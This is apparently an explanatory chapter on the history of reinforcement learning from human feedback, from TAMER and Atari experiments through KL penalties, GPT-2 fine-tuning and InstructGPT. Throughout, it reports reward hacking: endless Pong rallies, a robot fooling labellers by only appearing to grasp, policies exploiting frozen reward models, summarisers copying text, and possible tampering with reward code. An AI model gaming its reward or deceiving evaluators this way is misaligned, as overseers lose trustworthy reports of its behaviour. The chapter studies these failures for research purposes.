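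The method saves human time by using a lot of simulated time, about 70 hours for the backflip. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) objected that a physical robot may have no simulator to practise in. They extended TAMER to deep networks and trained programs to play Atari Bowling with 15 minutes of live feedback. The programs often scored higher than their trainers. Like the original TAMER, Deep TAMER depends on the trainer to think ahead. Language models have less need to limit practice, because they can generate practice responses without a physical environment.

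### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing them one at a time, using synthetic comparisons rather than human ones. Choosing which clips to compare by the ensemble's disagreement was not reliably useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The simulated robots needed many more comparisons to reach the same performance when the comparisons were between single frames instead of clips. On the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, fitting the reward model to numerical scores worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

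The most important result was that when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. Maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they kept the ball in play indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of strokes.

Leike, Martic and Legg explain that when feedback stops early, the policy keeps exploring, and the reward model has to predict rewards for situations no one has judged. If a prediction is too high, the policy learns to seek out those situations. In Pong, the early clips came from a policy that played at random. They presumably showed many lost points and few won ones, which would explain why the reward model learned about losing points but not about winning them.

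Continuing to collect feedback as the policy learns would fix this. Once the policy starts to play endless rallies, they appear among the clips, and labellers can mark them as worse than winning a point. More clips from a random policy would not necessarily help, because they would almost never include a long rally.

However, continued feedback corrects only what labellers can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The labellers approved, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

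### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined learning from human comparisons with imitation for two reasons. A policy that starts at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, which leaves labellers with nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

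An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings and then played by itself, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play. After the reward model had learned from these comparisons, the policy trained on the recordings again, now with predicted rewards added. It then trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, and after every round the annotator made new comparisons and the reward model trained further. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that judged clips by the game's score.

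Ibarz and colleagues used a version of deep Q-learning, which learns action values from stored experience. Because stored rewards would go out of date as the reward model changed, they recomputed the rewards with the current reward model whenever the algorithm reused old experience. Their results show that an algorithm can learn from a changing reward without policy gradients. The demonstrations continued to influence the policy after the initial imitation, through an extra loss that kept the value of the expert's action above the others by a set margin.

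The table gives average scores. The learned reward comes from a full run that also included 1,000 automatic comparisons, each ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the policy's early play.

| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
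| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Policies trained on the learned reward scored higher than those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other games. The true reward had an advantage because the policy received it at every step, while the comparisons used to learn a reward covered less than 1% of the policy's experience. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to surface for air. Running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying down left more time to shoot enemies.

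Adding comparisons to imitation improved the score on every game except Private Eye, where it helped only together with the automatic comparisons. Without demonstrations, comparisons led to no progress on Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. A single demonstrated episode was typically enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations hurt performance on Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly and the policy could easily do better.

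### When people reward the wrong progress

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with human labellers. Human comparisons gave better results than synthetic ones only on Beamrider, and clearly worse results on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. One cause was that labellers gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which hurt mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. The other was that labellers gave the kind of encouragement that had helped with Ant and Enduro in 2017.

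In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Labellers also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. Rewarding intermediate steps helps if those steps lead to the goal, but labellers can't easily tell whether they do from two-second clips.

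### Exploiting a finished reward model

The endless rallies came from a reward model that had seen only early play. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a fully trained reward model would still work if it was no longer updated. They took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original on any game, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

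These reward models had already guided one policy to a good result. The new policy took a different path through the game and found behaviour that the reward model overrated, an error that no comparison had corrected. A reward model that works for one training run may therefore not be accurate enough for another, even on the same game.

When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes, but they found no lasting exploitation of the reward model. This is the main experimental evidence for collecting feedback throughout training, but it comes from nine games with few runs each, and mostly from a simulated annotator with access to the true score. In the runs with human feedback, where labellers valued the wrong things, continued feedback kept training the policy towards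 the wrong goal.

### From reward learning to a research programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the same approach as a general way to align AI. The system first learns a reward function that represents what the user wants, then uses reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. Because these steps are separate, developers can check whether a system misbehaves because the reward model is wrong or because the policy has failed to maximise it. They can also switch to a better reinforcement learning algorithm without collecting a new kind of feedback.

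The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it, and suggested asking for an explanation as well. The analogy is strongest for tasks with a reliable check, and human judgement is not always reliable, as shown by the robot that only appeared to grasp.

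They expected several obstacles. People might be unable to supply enough feedback, and the reward model might be inaccurate in situations very different from those it had learned from. They thought the approach's greatest weakness might be that a system could exploit the reward model's errors. A system might also tamper with the feedback or the code that computes its reward, and a more accurate reward model would not prevent that. Finally, a policy can fail to learn the right behaviour even from a correct reward.

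Feedback during training addresses some of these problems, but it can only correct behaviour that has already happened. That is acceptable in a video game, where a bad outcome ruins only one episode. Leike and colleagues pointed out that some actions are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. To prevent such actions, a reward model has to be accurate about behaviour the policy has never tried, and the Atari experiments had shown that this was difficult.

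"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed recursive reward modelling, a form of iterated amplification, for tasks too complex for people to judge unaided. Developers first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants on simpler tasks, and the assistants then help people evaluate a more capable system. For example, people training a system to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and people would use these reports to judge the draft. The evaluation has to cover everything that matters, because the system may handle any neglected aspect arbitrarily.

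Leike and colleagues did not know whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next system or whether the process could correct itself. They also limited the proposal to one system and one user, leaving aside whose preferences should count, and warned that carrying it out would not be enough to achieve alignment.

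## The KL penalty and the move to language models

Most of the policies that learned Atari games and robot gaits from comparisons started by acting at random, and the best prepared had imitated a few recorded games, so training had little existing skill to damage. A language model, however, can already write fluent, relevant text before reinforcement learning starts. A reward model measures only some of what makes text good, so training that maximises its score can ruin the qualities it doesn't measure.

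Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books, using a reward from a program that estimated how likely a text was to be a positive product review. Without a KL penalty, the model gave very different passages the same continuation, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, produced slightly more varied gibberish with an equally high score.

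A KL penalty prevents this. The idea came from control theory. Other researchers had tried it in melody generation and chatbots before Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model learned from comparisons.

### Paying to change a system's behaviour

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers systems that move randomly from state to state when left alone. A controller can change the probabilities of the moves, and its total cost is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones plus a cost for each state the system visits. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone has an average cost of 0.5. Forcing it to land tails every time has a divergence cost of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the controller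 reduces the probability of heads to 0.27.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, called this class of problems KL control and applied the KL divergence to whole sequences of moves. RLHF can use the same objective because a response is a sequence of tokens. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to Kappen and Todorov.

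The uncontrolled system in this work was often a random walk. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a trained neural network instead. The researchers trained it to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, but the melodies it generated lacked direction, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then froze one copy of the network and trained another with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, and a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy.

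MIXER and AlphaGo had also started reinforcement learning from a network trained by imitation, but nothing kept the policy near that network during the reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues argued that letting the policy move away from it is safe only when the reward describes the whole task, which a short list of composition rules does not.

All three variants of the method almost eliminated the excessive repetition. In 192 comparisons, listeners significantly preferred melodies from each variant to those from the original network. A policy trained on the rules alone chose notes to which the frozen network gave a probability of about 0.026, the same as random choice among its 38 options, so it had lost what the network had learned from real songs. Listeners did not judge that policy's melodies, so the study shows that the rules and the penalty together improved on imitation, but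 not how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, revealed a weakness in the KL penalty. The policy learned to earn a high reward by writing a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add a separate rule against this. Even then, it tended to produce simple molecules with many carbon atoms, and their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, although that score was part of the reward. Carbon is very common in the strings the network had learned from, and a KL penalty gives little protection against an exploit to which the reference model already assigns a high probability.

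### Chatbots that asked too many questions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to conversation. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. The reward came mostly from signs of enjoyment in the person's replies, such as positive sentiment, laughter and length, with extra points when the bot asked a question. Training used only these stored exchanges, so it could not correct an overestimated reward for a new sentence by testing that sentence in conversation.

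Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn, always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences that were more cheerful and polite than before. Paid volunteers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The three versions with a KL penalty had average total scores of 14.0 to 14.7, and the three without one had 10.6 to 11.9.

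The penalised bots also drew more positive reactions than the original bot, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues thought this was because the rewards did not cover everything that makes a good conversation. The penalty had kept reinforcement learning from making the bot worse, but improving it required a better reward.

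### The optimum of the penalised reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of one unit of divergence. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. It treats each response's probability as a separate number to adjust and uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every probability is zero:

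$$r(x,y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\log\pi$ gives $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, and the constant must make the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

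Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. To check that this is the maximum, one can use the formula to rewrite the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so every other policy does worse.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these products by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

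| Penalty | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With $\beta=1$, a policy that always gives C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The base model scores higher, at 0.50, and the optimal policy scores 0.77. Under the optimal policy, every response has the same reward, 0.77, after subtracting its own share of the penalty. C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.23 because it is 3.4 times as likely as under the base model. B has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.23. A has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.77 because it is less likely than under the base model. Since no response scores above the average, the policy gradient is zero and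 training no longer changes the policy.

The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, but this has no effect here either, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The formula also shows how much the penalty protects against errors in the reward model. Suppose a nonsensical response is a billion times less likely than a sensible one under the reference model. For the optimal policy to write both equally often, the reward model would have to score the nonsense 20.7 higher than the sensible response if $\beta=1$, but only 2.1 higher if $\beta=0.1$. The same arithmetic applies to an excellent response that the reference model hardly ever writes, so it too needs a higher reward to become common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)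 notes that a language model seldom gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but that whole responses can have extremely small probabilities. These small probabilities are one reason to choose a reference model that already writes good responses, usually the one produced by SFT.

A KL penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, however good the others are. They conceded that one best answer may be enough for a translation or a summary, but a model that keeps a range of answers can also indicate how uncertain it is. They interpreted the optimal policy under the penalty as the reference model updated on evidence from the reward. A later method, direct preference optimization, rearranges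 the formula for this policy to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, training can only approach the optimal policy by sampling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual reward, which penalizes each token by its own part of the log ratio and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

### GPT-2 and choices among four

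Ziegler and colleagues combined this objective with PPO and the reward model of Christiano and colleagues. Their policy was GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, it continued a book excerpt with text that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In two other tasks, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read", the label people put before a short summary of their own post.

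Labellers saw four samples for each prompt and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The loss extends Bradley–Terry to four options using Luce's rule, with $y_b$ as the labeller's choice:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy's output changed, which had also happened with trainers' feedback in TAMER. Ratings also made poor work harder to detect, because a labeller who gave everything a 7 or an 8 could pass the quality checks.

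The researchers built the reward model from a copy of the language model. They rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the reference model, so that a given $\beta$ had roughly the same effect in each run. They hoped to train the policy and the reward model as one network, which might have made the reward model harder to exploit. But the policy trained on two million samples and the reward model on at most 60,000 human choices, and the researchers could not keep the shared network good at both tasks without overfitting to the choices.

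PPO then maximised the penalised reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, since the penalty is larger for a policy that concentrates on a few responses. It also keeps the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, because labellers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

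Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the price:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

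If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 11, $e_t$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change in $\beta$ to 2%. The target was 10 for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptive writing. A divergence of 10 is large because a typical continuation was then about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference model. For summaries, the researchers used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

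### Style from 5,000 choices

To check the method against a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues first used the review program as a simulated labeller that always picked the sample with the higher score. A policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did almost as well as one trained directly on the scores. Because they knew the true reward, they could also estimate the best possible policy at each divergence from the reference model, by drawing many samples from that model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, the policy was still well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. Training therefore moves toward the closed-form optimum, but a practical run may stop some way short of it.

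With real labellers, 5,000 choices were enough to train policies that labellers preferred to the untuned model on 88% of excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the descriptive task. Policies trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. In the sentiment task, labellers also preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the review program's scores on 77% of excerpts. This suggests that even a few thousand judgements made for the task were a better guide than a ready-made measure of something similar.

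These tasks were easy in some respects. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, and GPT-2 may already have had a good internal representation of sentiment, since an earlier language model had learned to classify it from very few examples. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (ICLR Blogposts) later reproduced the style tasks with new code and obtained nearly identical learning curves.

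### Summaries that copied

Training for summarisation started from GPT-2 without SFT and used 60,000 choices. The table shows how often labellers preferred the resulting policy's summaries to several alternatives.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then RLHF | 80% | 74% |
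| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy had learned to copy, which explains why it apparently wrote much better summaries than people did and yet lost to a rule that copies the opening of the text. It reproduced whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It chose what to copy and nearly always skipped opening words such as "hello" or "okay", but the untuned model skipped them too.

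Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article is usually true of the article. When the researchers checked 30 of the copying policy's summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news. The policy that had been through SFT before RLHF copied much less, 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate, because it swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. It scored better on ROUGE, the automatic measure of overlap with human summaries, but labellers still preferred the copying policy. InstructGPT later used the same order of training as this 2019 policy, with SFT first.

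Accuracy cannot fully explain the labellers' choices, since they also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying, which is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the models had matched the labellers' preferences, but that these sometimes differed from the researchers' own. The KL penalty could not correct this. Copied sentences are fluent, and the untuned model already copied some of the time, so the policy could copy more often without incurring a large penalty.

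Judging summaries was also difficult. Two people choosing at random among four samples would agree 25% of the time. Pairs of labellers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. Pairs of researchers agreed about 61% of the time on both, and a researcher and a labeller agreed 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries. More careful labellers would clearly have helped, but the researchers' own disagreements show that the choice itself was also hard. One summary may be more complete and another more accurate, and people weigh these qualities differently. The researchers suggested asking labellers to describe a summary's faults or to correct it, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

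### The reversed sign

During one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what labellers would rate worst. Ziegler and colleagues would normally have expected this to produce incoherent text, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

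The closed-form optimum explains why the output was fluent. If the rewards in the three-response example change sign and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy produces A 83% of the time, B 15% and C 2%. These responses are all still plausible under the reference model, but the worst is now the most likely. The penalty keeps text coherent regardless of what the reward encourages, so coherent output is not evidence that the reward is right. The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt training, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

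### Fresh comparisons and their cost

Ziegler and colleagues also compared collecting labels before reinforcement learning with collecting them throughout it, which they called online collection. They retrained the reward model 19 times in each online run. Online collection made no difference in the style tasks. In the summarisation tasks, labellers preferred the online policy to one trained on the same number of labels collected beforehand. They preferred it on 64% of Reddit posts, according to the paper's results table, although the introduction gives 71%, and on 65% of news articles.

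This supports the finding from the Atari experiments that a reward model needs comparisons of the policy's current behaviour, but the evidence is fairly weak because results varied a lot between runs and human labels were too expensive for repeated runs. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of posts.

Online collection was also hard to manage. Data collection, reward model training and PPO ran at the same time, so a fault in one stopped all three and was hard to isolate. Labels had to come back quickly, and the reward model might learn from a careless labeller's choices before quality checks identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues planned instead to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trained, and then collect the next batch of labels on the new policy's outputs. Labellers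 could then take as long as they needed to label each batch carefully.

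## The three-stage pipeline: from summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2019 summariser satisfied its labellers by copying, so the researchers changed how they collected judgements and trained a better summariser in 2020. In 2022 they used the same stages to train a model to respond to almost any written request.

### Better labels for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, as the 2019 team had planned, and after each batch retrained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far.

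This slower pace left time to train the labellers. New recruits all judged the same set of summaries, and for some comparisons they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the post might miss. In 2019, labellers had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another. Now, in a test on pairs of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

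The reward model became less accurate when the researchers left out low-confidence judgements, and it did not improve when they left out labels from the workers who agreed with them least. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually paid for only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. After filtering, the dataset held 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. They were first trained on these summaries with SFT. The reward model started from the SFT model and learned from 64,832 comparisons between two summaries. PPO then trained another copy of the SFT model, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05.

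The researchers also gave the critic, usually called the value model in language model training, its own network. In 2019 the critic had shared parameters with the policy, so early updates to it could damage what the policy had learned from pretraining. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory.

### Summaries that people preferred to their own

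Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries 61% of the time, but those of an SFT model ten times larger only 43% of the time. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries about 70% of the time. They also gave 45% of that policy's summaries the top overall score of 7, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries.

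Length accounts for some of this, since the RLHF policies wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. After a statistical adjustment for length, the larger policy's share of wins fell to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model. Copying does not explain the rest, because 46% of the larger policy's text came from the post, measured by shared two-word sequences, compared with 49% for the SFT model.

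The reward model picked up some details of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Optimizing a policy too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

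The experiment has an important gap because the SFT models had only casual summaries from Reddit to imitate. The project took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers could not afford an equal number of hours of high-quality demonstrations. Some of the advantage of RLHF may therefore have come from more careful human work, and not from comparisons or reinforcement learning as such.

### Prompts and demonstrations for InstructGPT

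InstructGPT extended this method to the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. People seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts and answered them. OpenAI used SFT to train a model on these answers, released a test version in early 2021, and collected the prompts that customers tried on it. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts per customer and removed personal information from the training prompts.

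| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human contribution per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The demonstrations were less varied than the first row suggests, because some labellers wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts from each such instruction by varying which examples they included.

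In one prompt, a labeller asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time. The labeller's demonstration was a plain list of nine ingredients.

The researchers trained the SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The loss on unseen demonstrations, which measures how well a model predicts a labeller's exact words, got worse after the first pass. That is normally a reason to stop, but labellers preferred the output of models trained for longer, so the loss was evidently a poor measure of response quality. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward model score.

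### From one ranking to many pairs

For the second stage, suppose a labeller sees four responses to the zucchini prompt: a complete list, a list without the beef, a list with invented quantities, and more of the recipe. If the labeller ranks them in that order, the complete list beats three others, the list without beef beats two, and the list with invented quantities beats one. That ranking gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before ties are removed. Ranking saves reading time but hides inconsistency, because a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C cannot also put C above A.

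The reward model learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs for a prompt. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response could then affect as many as eight gradient steps, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same step prevented the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

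Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. Larger reward models were less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. According to the main text, the reward model started from the SFT model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly for question answering. This was "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results.

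To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the labellers who trained it, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another about as often, so the model's single score for each response predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller did.

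### How PPO runs on text

PPO on text uses four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value model. In InstructGPT, the policy and reference model both started as copies of a second SFT model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The value model started as a copy of the reward model.

The policy writes a response to a customer's prompt, up to 1,000 tokens long. The reward model then reads the prompt and the complete response and gives one score, which PPO adds at the last token. The KL penalty applies to every token. For a response of $n$ tokens, the reward at token $k$ is

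$$R_k=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } k=n,\\ 0 & \text{if } k<n,\end{cases}$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before $y_k$. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$. The table works through an invented three-token response that the reward model scores at 1.5.

| Token | Probability, policy | Probability, reference | KL part | Reward model | Total |
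|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.014 | 0 | −0.014 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.006 | 0 | +0.006 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.022 | 1.5 | +1.478 |

The response is 4.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, yet the penalty subtracts only 0.03 in total. The penalty becomes large only when small differences add up over a long response. At the second token, the policy gets a small bonus because it now assigns the chosen word a lower probability than the reference model does.

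The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score complete responses, but it has to score unfinished text. Training applies no discount, so the final score counts in full even for the first word of a long response.

In each round, the policy generated 512 responses. PPO divided them into eight groups of 64, took one gradient step on each group with a clip range of 0.2, and then collected new responses. A full run used 256,000 responses, or 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps, with each prompt appearing about eight times. The robot experiments in the original PPO paper took 320 steps on each batch. With only eight steps, the policy had much less opportunity to move away from the version that generated the batch, so clipping probably took effect less often.

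Labellers gave low ratings to policies trained with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=0$ or $\beta=2$, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02.

### A smaller model that labellers preferred

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at following requests but not more capable in general. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday scenes continue, while GPT-3 scored 78%.

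Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses, so a good prompt could provide some of the benefit. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

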